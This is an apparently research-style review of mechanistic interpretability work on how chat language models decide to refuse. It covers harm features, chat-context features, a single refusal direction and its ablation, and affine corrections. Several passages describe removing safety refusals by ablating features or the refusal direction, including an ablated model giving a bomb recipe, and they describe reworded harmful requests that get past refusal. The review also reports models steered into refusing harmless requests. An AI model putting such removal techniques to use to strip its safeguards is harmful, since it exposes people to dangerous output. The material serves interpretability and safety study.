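Kazei groups Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 3B with Claude as models that decline by default, but the evidence for these two models is weaker than for Claude. Llama refused 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly, but a strong trigger tied to recent dates could produce the same figure. It also refused 62.9% of a sample from PopQA, a set of factual questions, compared with 1.7% for Qwen. This large difference doesn't show whether Llama's refusals begin with the chat format or with signs of ignorance. Gemma 2 2B is an even less convincing example, since it refused only a handful of questions from PopQA and a second set, TriviaQA.

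Claude 3.5 Haiku is therefore the only one of these models with direct evidence for both parts of the design: chat features that promote refusal and recognition that inhibits it. That evidence comes from a few prompts that Lindsey and colleagues chose because their method worked on them. They present their case studies as proof that a mechanism exists in particular contexts and don't guarantee that it operates in others.

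Kazei attributes the differences between models to post-training. Llama 3's developers included a stage that generated refusals for questions the model had answered confidently but wrongly, and Kazei found no equivalent in the reports on Qwen3 or Gemma. However, Ferrando and colleagues quote the Gemma 2 report as saying that its training included data that encouraged refusals in order to reduce invented facts. Kazei's explanation is plausible, since base models don't routinely apologise to users, but the comparison cannot establish it because the models also come from different families. A direct test would be to post-train one base model in two ways and look for the chat input in each resulting model.

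### What safety refusal would need to share

For safety refusal to have the same design, chat features would have to activate features that promote refusal, without input from harm features. Post-training can probably create such a connection. In a different model, trained to pursue a hidden goal, Lindsey and colleagues found that features related to the goal were active in every chat and received direct input from chat features. But they traced no such default for safety refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

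Researchers would also have to find a counterpart to the known-answer features, one that fires on acceptable requests and inhibits safety refusal. Such a feature may be harder for a model to learn. A model has to recognise Michael Jordan to name his sport, so the signal that suppresses the refusal is a by-product of finding the answer, but it can write a recipe without representing the recipe as acceptable. For safety refusal, it may be easier to learn what harmful requests have in common.

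If ablating such a feature made the model refuse a harmless request, the refusal would support the default account only if the model declined as though the request were harmful and its harm features were no more active than before. An apology for missing information could come from the can't-answer circuit instead.

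## Harmful-request features and what feeds them

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to map the circuit behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal to write an ad for cleaning with bleach and ammonia together. This circuit is separate from the can't-answer circuit.

### From two cleaning products to an apology

The graph starts with features for single words: cleaning, bleach and ammonia. Another group of features represents the dangers of mixing the two, and also covers related household products such as vinegar. From there the signal passes along a chain:

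danger of mixing → harmful request from a human → assistant should refuse → say "I" to open a refusal

The researchers grouped the features by hand and describe the boundaries between the last three groups as fuzzy. The assistant and refusal features also inhibit a separate group, which represents an assistant warning a user. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that post-training pushed the model so strongly towards its stock apology that the apology displaces a warning, which would also have been appropriate.

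They then ablated three groups in turn and read the model's most likely reply.

| Features removed | Effect inside the model | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing | The refusal chain and the warning features both weaken | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | The immediate refusal disappears, but the knowledge of the danger remains | Something closer to a public safety announcement |
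| Human and assistant | The refusal weakens and stops inhibiting the warning features | An immediate warning |

The late warning in the first row appeared because the researchers did not ablate anything on the words of the reply. Once the model had written "bleach" and "ammonia", those words activated the danger features again.

The first row matches the trigger account's prediction that the model complies without the signs of harm. The strength of the intervention again calls for caution, because the researchers pushed the features to minus two or minus three times their normal activity, not just to zero. The second row separates the representation of danger from the representation of a harmful request, both of which h has stood for so far. With only the danger representation intact, the model wrote about the hazard but did not refuse.

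When Lindsey and colleagues write that removing the human and assistant features suppresses the "default refusal", they mean the stock apology, "I apologize, but…", not that refusal was on before the model detected any harm. In this graph, refusal also inhibits a warning, whereas the default account requires benign features that inhibit refusal.

### Harm inside a chat

The third row shows that danger produces the apology only if the model also represents a person making a request to an assistant. In a second graph, for a plain question about how to make a bomb, features for requests about dangerous weapons likewise combine with features for chats and requests to activate the harmful-request and refusal features.

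The trigger may therefore be a conjunction of harm and chat context. With c as 1 in a chat and 0 elsewhere, one way to write this is:

s = −7 + 5h + 5c

A harmful request in a chat scores 3. Harm outside a chat, as in a news report about a poisoning, scores −2, and so does a chat without harm. The chat features push towards refusal in every conversation, much as they do in the can't-answer circuit, but in this example they are too weak to cause one alone. The default account is a claim about chats, so it depends on the score with c = 1 and h = 0. That score is negative, so a circuit that needs both chat and harm is still a form of the trigger account. If the chat weight were 8 instead of 5, the same circuit would refuse by default unless something else held it back. A positive edge from chat features to harmful-request features is therefore compatible with either account, and we need to know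 its size to tell them apart.

Chat format can strongly affect whether a model refuses. In *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), Gemma 4 E2B-IT, a small chat model from Google, refused 65 of 75 biology prompts with its chat template and none without it. This doesn't show that the model also had to detect harm to refuse. None of the five models in the study cleanly separated benign prompts from hazardous ones, so Gemma 4 may have a very low threshold for harm in biology, or may refuse prompts on that subject almost by default. Its refusals also vanished when the researchers capped replies at 80 tokens, which suggests that the count depended on text well after the first word.

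### How training could build a general feature

Besides graphs of single prompts, the cross-layer transcoder provides global weights, which estimate how strongly each feature affects every other feature across many texts. Lindsey and colleagues used these weights to trace the connections of a general harmful-request feature. They found that it receives input from features for particular harms, including assassination, criminals and blackmail, and feeds into refusal features in deeper layers. The features for particular harms are not specific to chats.

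As a check, Lindsey and colleagues drew graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a test set for safety refusals, and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the assistant refused, and the global weights connect these features strongly to one another. The features fall loosely into several groups of related meaning, based on what they write to the residual stream. The researchers take this as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single linear classifier.

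Some features fire on a specific harmful concept, such as a backdoor in computer hacking, mostly in text like that used for pre-training. Others fire on many kinds of harmful request, typically in a chat. The specific features provide positive input to the general ones. The researchers therefore hypothesize that the model learns many separate categories of harm in pre-training, and that fine-tuning then connects these to a general harmful-request feature, which any of them can activate and which triggers a refusal.

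They add that dictionaries trained only on pre-training text contained very few refusal features. This is weak support, because a dictionary learns patterns that are common in its training text, and an assistant's apologies are rare in pre-training text. The dictionary could therefore lack refusal features that the model has. Yeo and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues both used autoencoders trained on the activity of base models and found features in them that control refusal in the chat versions. So at least some of the directions that refusal uses seem to exist before fine-tuning, whatever their role is at that point.

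Base models can also refuse requests, according to *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Commenters suggested that the refusals could come from ChatGPT transcripts in the pre-training data or from developers' filtering of unsafe text from that data. If the transcripts are the cause, some of the connections that the hypothesis attributes to fine-tuning would form during pre-training, but they would still run from harm to refusal.

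### Adding harm features to harmless requests

If harm features trigger refusal, adding them to a harmless request should make the model refuse it. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, tested this in the 2-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. They wrote three harmless requests that Gemma answered but was close to refusing: one for a strategy for hugging a person, one about running a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and one about getting a client to pay for a service.

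To find features that might change this, they first measured how far the model's activity at layer 15 extends along a direction known to control refusal. They then calculated the gradient of that measurement with respect to activity at layer 5, which tells how much the measurement would change if the earlier activity changed slightly. A feature whose direction lines up with the gradient should increase refusal:

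feature's score = gradient · feature's direction, summed over the tokens of the request

The highest-scoring features represented sinister readings of each request. They included sexual content and domination for the hug, death and infectious disease for the experiment, and scams and concealment for the payment. The researchers added one feature at a time, usually at about its highest recorded activity, and only on the tokens of the request. Gemma then refused, and its reasons matched the added feature. With the infectious-disease feature, for example, its refusal expressed concern about a potentially dangerous pathogen. A reader of the post objected that a model may commit to refusal first and make up a justification afterwards, so the stated reasons are weaker evidence than the gradients.

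This experiment resembles the test with both kinds of content, because the request still contains something harmless, the hug. The simple default formula, in which harm has no weight, predicts that Gemma would keep answering, so the result counts against it. Formulas between the two accounts fit the result more easily. In the worked example, a request with both kinds of content scores 1 − b, so a refusal requires only that b is below 1, even if it is positive. The added harm was also much stronger than in an ordinary request, and the three requests were chosen to be borderline.

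COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) found the opposite in a different model, gpt-oss-20b. This open model from OpenAI has a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLPs. The researchers trained transcoders on it and found features that fire only on harmful prompts. Removing these features eliminated refusal. Injecting them into benign prompts had no effect, even at high strengths, so the features were necessary for refusal but not sufficient.

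No formula from the earlier range reproduces this pattern, because b would have to be below 0 for the first result and above 1 for the second. Freer choices of weight do. With a constant of −1, a harm weight of 3 and a benign weight of 4, the four scores are:

- harmful only: 2, refuses
- benign only: −5, answers
- neither: −1, answers
- both: −2, answers

This would be a trigger with suppression, in which benign content outweighs the harm. A conjunction fits equally well if refusal also requires something else that harmful requests contain and the injection did not supply. Neither explanation involves a default, provided the researchers removed the features by setting them to zero.

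The same study suggests why injection might fail. A probe could tell harmful from benign content with 91% accuracy by layer 7 of the model's 24, but the decision to refuse did not settle until about layer 20. That leaves about 13 layers in which other signals could affect the decision.

### Removing them from harmful ones

Yeo and colleagues provided the main evidence that suppressing harm features weakens refusal features. The strength and limits of that evidence come from their method. They compared pairs of requests, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the difference in the first token. They considered only the ten features in each layer closest to the refusal direction, and kept the 20 with the largest estimated effects. They treat seven shared features in Gemma and ten in Llama as refusal features.

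Suppressing these shared features made the models comply far more often than suppressing the category-specific ones, even within a category. In Llama, suppressing the category-specific features alone had little effect. However, the researchers froze each set of features at its original values while they changed the other, so the refusal features could not respond to the loss of the harm signal. When the researchers left the refusal features free to respond, their activity fell. The small effect in Llama therefore does not show that it keeps refusing by default after losing its harm signal.

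The study also examined harmful requests reworded to seem harmless. The researchers compared each disguised request that succeeded with a plainly harmful version that the model refused. In Llama, successful disguises lowered the refusal features by 40% and the harm features by only 10%, while failed disguises lowered the refusal features by 10%. In Gemma, successful disguises lowered the refusal features by 73% and the harm features by 49%. So in Llama, something in a successful disguise weakens refusal while leaving most of the harm signal in place, as the trigger-with-suppression account predicts. In Gemma, the disguise also hides much of the harm.

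Prakash and colleagues searched more widely and removed a separate set of features for each prompt. Before the ablations, Gemma complied with 4 of 861 harmful prompts and Llama with 71. Afterward, Gemma complied with 33% and Llama with 70%. Ablating equal numbers of random active features succeeded only 5 times in Gemma and never in Llama, so the chosen features clearly affect whether the models refuse. It is less clear what those features represent. Some concern harm and violence, but most have labels related to programming or punctuation. Three people assigned the features to categories of harm using the features' labels and top examples, and their choices matched the categories suggested by the features' activity only 13% of the time.

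The dormant features in this study switch on after other features are removed. In Llama, 74% of them switched on at system tokens, and about 97% of those did so at the token that marks the beginning of the text. That token comes before the request, and attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, so activity there can't depend on what the person asked, except through the researchers' choice of which features to remove. Most of Llama's dormant features are therefore unlikely to be a second detector of harm in the request. They may be a general response to the removal that happens to push towards refusal.

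Prakash and colleagues also increased the activation of the dormant features on that first token while the models processed harmless requests. When asked about the benefits of meditation, Gemma called it potentially harmful if the increase was moderate. With larger increases, it called meditation illegal and refused to answer. Llama produced broken sentences containing the word "no". A constant increase, unrelated to the content of the request, can evidently make Gemma refuse. A default would work in the same way, but the researchers added this increase themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that an unmodified model has such a default.

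### Harmful requests, alarming words and distressing subjects

Harm features could respond to alarming words rather than to harm itself. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, published in July 2026, Alex Kwon tested harmful and harmless requests, each with and without alarming wording, using 120 requests of each of the four types. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a standard collection, and Kwon split them by whether they contained words from a fixed list of alarming terms. The harmless requests with alarming wording came from XSTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a Python process. The harmless requests with plain wording came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B.

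| Request | Refused | Average harm-probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, plain words | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, alarming words | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, plain words | 8% | 0.035 |

A logistic regression, which fits the log-odds of refusal as a weighted sum, gave harm a weight of 5.12 and alarming wording 2.20. The regression's constant is not the disputed b, because the requests in the bottom row are ordinary instructions with plenty of benign content.

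The top two rows couldn't have shown an effect of wording because the model refused every request in them. Kwon therefore repeated the experiment on SmolLM2, which refuses less readily. SmolLM2 refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words and 59% of those without, compared with 12% of harmless requests with alarming words. For this model, wording has a small effect on refusal, much smaller than the effect of harm.

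The gap between 59% and 8% is harder to interpret. The two harmless groups come from different collections and differ in style as well as vocabulary, so Kwon treats the gap as an upper limit on the effect of alarming words. The harmless but alarming requests have a low probe score, 0.225, but this may still represent a moderate amount of perceived harm, because the probe was trained on AdvBench and averages only 0.49 on XSTest's unsafe requests. The score therefore doesn't establish that Qwen refuses these requests without detecting harm. Kwon had earlier concluded that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm, but withdrew the claim when the crossed experiment showed that refusals of alarming but harmless requests had produced the result.

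Messages disclosing suicidal thoughts are another case in which the subject is harmful but the request is not. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave such posts to eight chat models. Depending on the dataset, Phi-4-mini declined to engage with 21–28% of them and Llama 3.1 8B with 10–19%. Most of the other models rarely declined, so a serious subject alone does not reliably trigger refusal. The refusals that did occur appeared to use the same mechanism as refusals of harmful requests. The researchers built a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out any that mentioned suicide or self-harm. Removing this direction nearly eliminated explicit refusals of the disclosures in both Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

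When the researchers added labels for the themes that a classifier had found in Reddit posts, such as self-hate and loneliness, Llama's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%. If the mere presence of such concepts drove refusal, the labels should have increased it. The replies alone don't show why refusals fell. The labels may have helped the model recognise that nobody was asking for anything harmful, which would fit the trigger account, or they may have activated a feature for legitimate requests for support, which would fit the default account.

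Goel and colleagues also drew attribution graphs in three small models for 20 replies that gave too little attention to the disclosure. In Gemma, concepts of distress led to hedging and negation. In Llama, references to suicide passed through concepts of depression to an apology and the formatting of a forum post. In Qwen, concepts of suicide risk activated concepts of crisis services, but the structure of a supportive letter shaped the reply. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and a language model labelled the features, but in all three models recognition of risk did not determine the form of the reply, much as Claude could represent the danger of bleach and ammonia without refusing.

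### The features that a graph leaves out

Nearly all this evidence comes from features that were active, and the default account depends on features that keep others inactive. A feature's activity cannot fall below zero, so the two simple formulas for a harmful-request feature become:

trigger: activity = max(0, 5h − 2)

default: activity = max(0, 3 − 5g)

Under both accounts, the harmful-request feature has zero activation on a harmless request. An attribution graph includes only active features, so it omits this feature, along with any edge from a benign feature that suppressed it. The benign feature might still appear, but only for its other effects, such as helping to choose the first word of a recipe. Both accounts therefore predict a graph with no sign of suppressed refusal. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge the general problem in their study of a jailbreak, where they could not tell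 from their graphs why the refusal features had failed to activate.

Graphs of refusals are more useful. The graph for bleach and ammonia shows danger features contributing to the refusal. Under the simple default formula, chat features would drive the refusal with no contribution from harm features, so that formula is wrong for this prompt. But the graph again would not show an inactive benign feature that would have blocked the refusal if active.

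Even the ablation of the danger features does not rule out refusal by default. Those features might work partly by switching off a benign feature that normally blocks refusal. Removing them would then let the benign feature become active, and the model would write the advertisement, as it did. The graph contains no sign of such a route, but it could not show one that runs through an inactive feature.

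The global weights do not solve the problem, because they are averages that count a connection mainly on texts where the receiving feature is active. A benign feature that keeps harmful-request features at zero would be active mainly on other texts. Effects on attention are another gap. A later article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a "refuse and redirect" feature, which is active when the assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. When the model withholds a correct answer, this feature interacts negatively with features that attention heads use to select the answer. Benign features could affect refusal through attention in a similar way.

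The autoencoder studies have a different bias. Yeo et al. and Prakash et al. both started with the features closest to the refusal direction. A benign feature that opposes refusal would tend to point in the opposite direction, so this first step would exclude it.

Lee and colleagues came closest to finding such features. For the request about hugging, they listed the features that would increase refusal and the five with the most negative scores, which should reduce refusal if added. Those five included features for social gestures, farewells, greetings and accepting visitors, which all fit an innocent reading of a hug. But a negative score doesn't mean that the feature was active on the request, or that Gemma would have refused without it, and the researchers did not report removing any of the five.

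No published study appears to have ablated benign features during a harmless request and checked whether a safety refusal followed, though the tools exist. Lindsey and colleagues found the known-answer features by tracing the inputs to suppressed can't-answer features. Researchers could apply the same procedure to the harmful-request features while the model reads a request for a recipe, then set any inhibitory features they find to zero. The request would have to be plainly harmless. Gemma was already close to refusing the hugging request, so a refusal after ablation could come from a weak trigger that the benign features had been suppressing.

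## The single refusal direction and its zero point

Before most of the feature studies appeared, Arditi and colleagues found a way to control refusal without identifying any features. They took the difference between a model's average activity on harmful requests and its average activity on harmless ones. Yeo and colleagues later started their search for features from the resulting direction, as did Prakash and colleagues.

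### Finding the direction

The researchers took 128 harmful instructions from standard test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. At each layer, and at each template token after the request, they calculated

r = μ − ν

where μ is the average activity vector for the harmful instructions and ν is the average for the harmless ones. The vector r points from the harmless average to the harmful one, and its length is the distance between them.

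This gave one candidate for every pairing of a layer with a token position. The researchers tested the candidates on 32 further instructions of each kind and kept those that met three conditions:

- Adding the candidate had to push the average refusal metric for harmless instructions above zero.
- Ablating it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions almost unchanged.
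- It had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction near the end might only control whether the model writes a word such as "I".

They chose the remaining candidate direction whose ablation lowered the refusal metric most on harmful instructions. In Llama 3 8B, this direction came from layer 12 of 32.

### Removing it and adding it

The two interventions are the ablation and steering described earlier. Ablation changes the activity x to x − (r̂ · x) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one, and steering changes it to x + r.

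The researchers ablated the direction r at every layer and token, so that no part of the model could use it. When they added r instead, they did so at every token but only at the layer it came from. The size of the addition is natural in one respect, since it equals the usual distance between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports tests of 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, these models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions and seldom refused harmless ones. Ablating the refusal direction cut Llama 3 8B's refusals from 95% to 1%. The share of its replies that a separate model judged safe fell less, from 97% to 15%, partly because a reply can be harmless without being a refusal. For example, when asked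 how to make a bomb, one ablated model gave a recipe based on baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt.

Adding the direction instead made Gemma 7B refuse harmless requests. It declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful", and called a list of present continuous verbs illegal and unethical. These are worded as safety refusals, so the direction does more than make the model say that it lacks an answer. Ablation also does more than block stock refusal phrases, since an ablated Llama 3 8B repeated a sentence beginning "I cannot provide instructions" when asked to.

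Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. It is necessary in that models stop refusing harmful requests when they cannot use it, and sufficient in that adding r alone makes them refuse harmless requests. Neither result shows what normally produces activity along the direction.

Both claims also need qualifying. The researchers made the ablation permanent by editing the weights, then measured how often the models produced harmful replies. For Llama 2 7B, the rate was 80% without the developer's standing instructions, which tell the model to avoid harmful content, and 23% with them. Llama 2 could evidently still follow those instructions to some extent without the direction. The same instructions made little difference to the Qwen models. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that steering against a single direction cut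 refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. As for sufficiency, adding the direction to Llama 3 70B gave an average refusal metric of 0.13 on the harmless test instructions, barely better than even odds of refusal, compared with 7.7 for Llama 3 8B.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets ablation and addition more cautiously. It finds separate directions for different categories of refusal, and uses these interventions to test whether a direction is relevant to refusal, not to establish that the direction normally mediates it.

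### Why both accounts predict this result

If models refuse only when they detect harm, harmful requests add a signal along the refusal direction r. If models refuse by default, every request in a chat starts with that signal, and benign content removes it. In both cases, the signal is present on harmful requests and absent on harmless ones, so subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful requests recovers it.

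The interventions don't distinguish the trigger account from the default account either. Both predict that a model will stop refusing a harmful request when r is ablated. On the trigger account, the ablation removes the harm signal, while on the default account it removes a standing refusal signal, as benign content would have done. Both also predict that adding r to a harmless request will make the model refuse, because this either supplies a harm signal or restores the standing one.

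This is a special case of the general problem that familiar requests cannot show whether models refuse by default or only when they detect harm. The subtraction μ − ν makes the problem worse because it cancels everything the two sets of requests have in common, including the disputed constant b, which would settle the question.

Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from four chat models and measured activity along it in the corresponding base models. The base models' activity already lined up with the direction on harmful instructions, and much less on harmless ones. This suggests, as the autoencoder studies did, that refusal uses a distinction that exists before post-training. If that distinction represents harm, the result fits the trigger account. But a difference between averages doesn't show which set of requests moved away from neutral, and the researchers acknowledge that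 the direction's meaning is unclear.

### What a projection of zero means

Ablation zeroes the activity's projection onto r, which is how far the activity extends along r. This removes refusal only if zero is a level at which the model doesn't refuse. Marshall and colleagues argue that researchers had assumed this without justification. A model's typical activity is often far from the zero vector, and the typical level of a behaviour isn't necessarily "none".

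An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose two models refuse whenever the projection at some layer is above a threshold:

| | Harmful average | Harmless average | Threshold | Projection set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 3 | 5 | Below 5, so it complies |
| Model B | −1 | −6 | −4 | Above −4, so it refuses |

Model B's averages and threshold are all 9 lower than model A's, but the two models behave identically on ordinary requests. In both, harmful requests are 3 above the threshold and harmless ones are 2 below it, matching the scores of 3 and −2 from the earlier formulas. The difference between the averages is 5 in both models, so a researcher would calculate the same r, and adding r to a harmless request makes both refuse.

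Ablation nevertheless gives opposite results. In model B, it raises the projection of harmful requests from −1 to 0, slightly further into the range where the model refuses. It also raises the projection of harmless requests from −6 to 0, so model B refuses those too. A researcher who saw model B still refusing harmful requests might wrongly conclude that it refuses by default once the harm signal is gone.

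Marshall and colleagues correct for this by measuring from a reference point. In the notation used here, their formula is:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂ + (r̂ · ν) r̂ + αr

The first two terms are ordinary ablation. The third adds back the projection of the average harmless request, and the fourth adds a chosen multiple of r. Every request ends up at the harmless average along r when α = 0, and at the harmful average when α = 1. In the example, α = 0 gives a projection of 3 in model A and −6 in model B, and both models comply. A function with such a constant term is called affine, hence the word in the paper's title.

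They tested the formula on ten models. The clearest evidence for it came from Hermes Eagle, which is built on RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. After ordinary ablation of the refusal direction, the model answered a harmful request with a string of digits and word fragments. With the corrected formula and α = 0, it complied in coherent sentences. The researchers inspected the activity vectors and found that ordinary ablation was too strong in this model. Zero can therefore lie far from a model's normal range. But the ablated model produced nonsense, not a refusal, so it isn't an example of model B.

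*MidSteer* (2026) gives the same warning in mathematical form. It treats ideal removal of a concept as the smallest affine change that makes the activity uncorrelated with that concept. It proves that plain ablation achieves this if the activity averages zero and its components are uncorrelated and equally variable. Real activity may not meet either condition.

The problem probably doesn't affect the original result much, because of how Arditi and colleagues chose their directions. They required that ablation leave the model's responses to harmless instructions almost unchanged, and a candidate that behaved as in model B would have failed that condition. Zero is therefore a fairly ordinary value on harmless requests for the directions they chose.

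A comparison in Llama 3 8B supports this. Subtracting r instead of ablating it also reduced refusals to 1%. On text typical of the model's own replies, however, subtraction raised prediction error from 0.195 to 0.441, whereas ablation raised it only to 0.213. Subtraction moves activity on harmless prompts well past its usual level, while ablation leaves it close to that level.

In these models, ablation moves a harmful request roughly to the level of a harmless one, which should stop refusal under both accounts. The affine correction makes the match more exact, which improves control but doesn't help choose between the accounts. Its reference point is the average harmless request, which is full of benign content and so can't be used to determine b.

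The corrected formula doesn't give perfect control either. Llama 3 8B responded most similarly to harmful and harmless prompts at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, slightly beyond the two averages. At the averages themselves (α = 0 and α = 1), the prompt still influenced whether the model refused. Marshall and colleagues suggest that their direction may be flawed or that removing it doesn't fully erase the information.

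### Activity along the direction on harmless prompts

If refusal is on by default, harmless prompts might produce activity towards refusal that later layers cancel. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-14B, where harmless prompts had positive projections onto the refusal direction in middle layers and negative ones in the final layers. This suggests that the model starts out inclined to refuse and stops once it has checked the request. But a positive projection isn't necessarily above the threshold for refusal, and the typical projection may change between layers for reasons unrelated to refusal. The researchers also took the direction from layer 25 of 40, and the same vector may represent something different in other layers.

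*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) provides a more direct hint by measuring the outputs of individual components. At the last token of the prompt, the MLP outputs generally pointed towards refusal, about equally on harmful and harmless prompts. The attention heads were more selective, and several pointed towards refusal on harmful prompts but fell to zero or below on harmless ones, most visibly in Phi4-Mini and Qwen3-4B. The study suggests that the MLPs supply a "tonic refusal signal" whatever the input, and that attention adjusts the total according to the content.

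The default account requires a constant push towards refusal from the MLPs. μ − ν could not reveal this push, because a contribution common to both sets of prompts cancels. But a constant push doesn't necessarily make b positive. In model A, the MLPs could contribute 3 to every request, and harmful content could add 5 through attention. The model would still refuse only after detecting harm, because 3 is below its threshold of 5. The behaviour of the attention heads is also ambiguous. A head that goes from positive to zero looks like a harm signal switching off, while one that goes from zero to negative looks like benign content suppressing refusal. This reading again assumes that zero is neutral for each head.

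A better test would remove the attention heads' contributions, keep the MLPs' constant push toward refusal, and check whether the model refuses a harmless request. The test couldn't replace the heads' outputs with their averages over harmless prompts, because those averages would include any suppression of refusal that occurs on harmless prompts.

### Changing the dose of harm

Most studies of the refusal direction compare entire requests, which differ in many ways besides harm. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight chat models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on prompts that differed by a single word. They paired 24 alarming words with neutral words of similar length, such as "bomb" with "garden", and appended each word to the same 96 requests. Any difference between the two versions in the model's activity just before its reply therefore came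 from the word.

Part of this difference was similar across requests and words, and the researchers used its average as a direction. One unit of dose is the average shift that an alarming word causes in that model. They added multiples of this shift to the last two tokens before the reply and counted refusals:

| Change | Effect on refusals across the eight models |
|---|---|
| Dose of +1.5, original request | Up 4 to 39 percentage points |
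| Dose of −1.5, request with an alarming word | Down 9 to 28 percentage points |
| Random direction of equal size | At most 2 percentage points |

Half the dose had a smaller effect in the same direction. In Qwen3.5-4B, refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests kept falling as the dose decreased to −3.

The study also improves on Alex Kwon's comparison of alarming and plain wording, which drew its two groups of harmless requests from different collections. Zhang and colleagues took harmless requests that the models refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym not associated with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points, whereas replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2. Wording therefore affects refusal even when the request's purpose stays the same.

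These results are evidence against the simple default formula, as are those Lee and colleagues got by adding harm features to harmless requests. A further test used harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. Appending some of the most alarming words to them raised refusals by 37 points compared with appending neutral words.

But a dose-response curve estimates only the harm weight, which is the slope of the score, and not its starting point b, because every request in the study had content of its own. The added word may also have weakened benign features, since in nearly all the refusals of harmless requests, the model treated the word as part of the request.

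If models refuse by default, signs that a request is acceptable should suppress refusal. The researchers first chose 24 words by hand that might signal an acceptable request, in groups that included educational, professional and defensive terms. None of the groups lowered refusal reliably, and words about containment raised it by 7.5 points. The researchers then searched the vocabulary and found that words for literary style worked much better, lowering refusal by 19 points on harmful requests and by 30 points on harmless requests that had been wrongly refused.

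If models refused by default until they detected evidence of a legitimate purpose, the hand-chosen words should have supplied some. Perhaps a single word is too weak, or the model has learned to discount such claims. Style words may be a form of benign content, but they may also suppress a refusal triggered by harm. The models did write in the requested style, so the words changed the task as well as the tone.

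The study complicates the finding that the MLPs' contribution is constant and attention's is selective. In Qwen3.5-4B, late MLPs contributed 73% of the shift that alarming words caused, while attention reading the word directly contributed 1%. So the MLPs' contribution isn't constant, at least for single words. The two findings may both be right, because they come from different models and one concerns whole requests while the other concerns added words.

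### The circuit behind the value

A direction that changes refusal when researchers intervene on it might still play little part in ordinary refusals. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested this in Qwen2.5-7B by tracing how earlier layers produce the projection at layer 15. They treated the model as a network whose edges each carry one component's output to a later component.

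Researchers first ran harmful prompts with the refusal direction ablated throughout the model. They then restored the original activity on selected edges and measured how much of the projection onto that direction returned at layer 15. Restoring a connected set of 699 of the 260,956 edges recovered almost 99% of the projection.

A separate set of 3,000 edges allowed them to test whether refusal depends on that value. They removed these edges' contributions and then restored only the projection at layer 15, leaving the rest of the activity there as it was:

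| Condition | Refusal log-odds on harmful prompts |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 4.9 |
| 3,000 chosen edges ablated | −9.7 |
| Same edges ablated, projection restored | 4.1 |

Restoring one number per token, the value along the refusal direction, brought back 94.2% of the lost refusal signal. This is stronger evidence than ablation alone that the value matters, because the rest of the damage remained. Ablating random sets of edges hardly changed refusal.

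Yet this circuit doesn't show how the projection gets its value. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu compared the normal run with one in which the projection was zero, not with a harmless request. The circuit would therefore include any edge that pushes towards refusal, whether it does so on every prompt or only in response to harm. They acknowledge that the edges rebuild the value after a particular ablation and don't necessarily show how it forms from the request.

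For sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, they did compare natural inputs. They instructed the model to be sycophantic or not, then replaced only its activity along a sycophancy direction with the value from the opposite instruction. This removed about 30% of the difference in the model's preferences, although steering along the direction strongly affected its replies. A connected circuit for the natural difference was also far larger, and still incomplete at 200,000 edges.

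Refusal may be simpler, but the equivalent experiment would be informative. Researchers could trace which edges account for the difference in projection between matched harmful and harmless requests, then measure each edge's neutral level on an input with neither kind of content. If the edges are near their neutral level on harmless requests and rise on harmful ones, harmful content is adding the signal. If they are near it on harmful requests and fall on harmless ones, benign content is removing the signal.

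## Several refusal directions and refusal cones

Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls refusal in each model, but their method always selects exactly one. Other directions might work just as well, and different kinds of refusal might have different directions. If refusing unsafe requests and refusing questions the model can't answer depend on separate parts of the model, one kind of refusal could be a default even if the other isn't.

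### Searching for directions that work

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They started with a random vector r and adjusted it step by step, leaving the model itself unchanged, until it met three goals as closely as possible:

- When r is ablated, the model answers harmful requests.
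- When r is added, the model refuses harmless requests.
- When r is ablated, the model's replies to harmless requests stay the same.

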